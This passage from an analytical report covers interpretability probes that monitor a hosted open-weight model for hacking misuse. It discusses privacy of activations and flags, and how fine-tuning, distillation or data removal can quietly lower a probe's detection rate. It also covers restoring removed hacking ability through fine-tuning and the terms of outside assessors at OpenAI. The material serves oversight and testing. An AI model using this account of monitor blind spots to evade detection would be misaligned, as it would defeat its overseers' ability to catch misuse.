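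Probes are better for privacy than external monitors in one respect. An external monitor that checks 1,000 harmless sessions reads the text of all 1,000. At Goodfire's false-positive rate, the probes would pass about 55 of them to a second model, and the system could delete the activations from the rest right after scoring them.

A company that stores activations should protect them as carefully as the text, because they can reveal its contents. Goodfire's detector for Rakuten used activations to locate phone numbers and addresses, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn activations into rough descriptions. If the host sends flagged sessions to a second model run by another company, that company also receives the customer's text.

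The flags are sensitive data too. If attacks are rare, most flags will be false, and each false alarm could leave a record linking an innocent employee to suspected hacking. Deleting the record once a reviewer dismisses the flag would limit the damage, but the company would lose a useful hard negative (a harmless example that the monitor mistook for an attack) for retraining.

The most private arrangement would send flags only to the customer. A malicious customer could ignore them, so this would do little to protect the public. A reasonable compromise would send the host only flags about weapons and serious intrusions, and only after a second model confirms them. Reward hacking mostly harms the customer, so the host has little reason to see flags about it.

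### Fine-tuned models and new versions

Many customers fine-tune open models, which means training them further on their own data. This changes the activations, so a probe built for the original model may no longer fit. If fine-tuning changes a token's activations from $x$ to $x+\Delta$, a linear probe's score becomes

$$s' = w\cdot(x+\Delta)+b = s+w\cdot\Delta$$

The last term can be positive, negative or close to zero, and it can differ between harmless and malicious text. Nobody can tell which from the customer's training data alone. Fine-tuning a model to write insurance letters might have no effect on a hacking probe's scores, or it might lower all of them.

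Monitor A from the earlier example shows what could happen if its threshold stays at 1.60. Its harmless scores average 0 and its malicious scores average 3.07.

| Effect of fine-tuning on the scores | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 5.5% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 83% | 1.8% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 98% | 14% |
| Only malicious scores fall, by 1 | 68% | 5.5% |

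When all the scores fall, the customer gets about a third as many false flags and may think the monitor has improved, although it misses more than twice as many attacks. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 would fix this without retraining. The last row is more worrying because the number of flags hardly changes, so the customer can't tell from ordinary traffic that the monitor now misses almost a third of attacks. A new threshold couldn't fully restore its performance, because the two groups of scores now overlap more.

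The customer therefore has to test the monitor on attacks as well as on ordinary work. The quickest check is to run a saved set of labeled sessions through the fine-tuned model and compare the monitor's scores with the old ones. This can miss changes in behavior, because the saved sessions contain the old model's commands. Some tests should therefore have the fine-tuned model generate its own commands in new sessions. Running 200 of these would cost about $1,400 if each cost $7.18, as the blogger's coding session described earlier did. If 100 of them were independent attacks, that would usually be enough to notice a fall in the detection rate from 93% to 83%.

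A host can also change the activations even if customers don't fine-tune the model. Base Labs has a team working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and on distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Quantization may shift the scores only slightly, but a distilled model has its own activations, possibly with a different number per token, and needs new probes. Base Labs also expects many people to build on a model's first release, and it wants a repeatable process for updating models as new data becomes available. Goodfire or the host would need to recheck the probes as part of that process.

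The old probes might still work on Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 a little further. If Moonshot trained it from scratch, the probes would be close to useless, because nothing would make the new model represent an intrusion with the same pattern of numbers.

### Removing hacking data from the model

Moonshot says it removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. This kind of safeguard comes with the weights, so it also applies when people run the model on their own machines. It doesn't depend on a hosting company, raises no false flags and doesn't require anyone to read customers' sessions.

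It is hard to remove a model's ability to attack without also removing useful skills. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as an open research question. The lab has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Hacking is probably one of the hardest capabilities to separate, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has much of the ability needed to exploit one. Removing enough data to stop an attacker might also make the model less useful to security teams.

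Users can also restore some of the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the model on hacking manuals or giving an agent a manual to read while it works. A capable criminal group could manage this, though the effort and skill required may still stop casual users. Data removal also wouldn't stop the agent that logs in with somebody else's password, since logging in takes only an ordinary command.

Moonshot's statement doesn't show how much ability the model lost. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI, so outsiders usually can't check what a developer removed. But they can test the resulting model. The British and American government institutes that measured Kimi K3's ability to exploit known software weaknesses could repeat the test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, before and after fine-tuning it on hacking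 material. If a small amount of fine-tuning restored the ability, the removal would offer little protection against a determined attacker.

Kimi K3 also remains available. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so an attacker who finds the new version less helpful can go back to the old one. The lab therefore recommends releasing models in stages and helping defenders prepare, as well as testing the model.

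A host could use both data removal and a hacking probe, but removing the data might make the probe less accurate. A model that has seen few attacks may represent the difference between an attack and legitimate work less clearly, so Goodfire should test the probe's detection rate on Kimi K3.1 Pro even if the false-positive rate looks normal.

### Goodfire's work for OpenAI

Goodfire can study open models without permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to see inside closed ones. A November 2026 agreement with OpenAI gives it some of that access. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyze the models' internals. The main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs and to improve the models' alignment.

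OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI improve its models. Such work can make the models safer, but it gives the public less independent information than an assessment written for outsiders.

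Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems that assessors find before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a model behaves badly and no outsider could exploit the information.

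Apollo Research's terms are more detailed. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions Transluce staff will work under during a six-week pilot. Goodfire's terms may differ from both. Goodfire could make its findings easier to judge by publishing what OpenAI may remove, how long OpenAI may delay publication,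 and whether OpenAI pays for the work.

None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Von Arx told NPR, although Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Goodfire may need Slack less than the other assessors if its job is mainly to analyze activations. But employees' messages could reveal a problem in a training run that nobody had asked Goodfire to examine.

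Another concern is that Goodfire could be sold. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable otherwise. Refusing an offer of more than $5 billion is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it could accept a later one. Goodfire describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests but doesn't prevent a sale.

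If OpenAI bought Goodfire, one of Moonshot's competitors would supply the monitors for Moonshot's model, Kimi. OpenAI could stop updating them, and the existing probes would become less useful with each new version of Kimi. Depending on the contracts, OpenAI might also gain access to flagged sessions from companies that had chosen not to use its models. Baseten and its customers could protect themselves now by negotiating the right to keep using and retraining the probes after a sale, and by keeping flagged sessions on their own systems.

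Customers can test Goodfire's monitors for Kimi K3 by staging their own attacks and measuring how many the monitors detect, so for now Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are not a strong reason to distrust the monitors. The ties matter more for claims that customers can't check, such as a favorable report by Goodfire on a closed OpenAI model.
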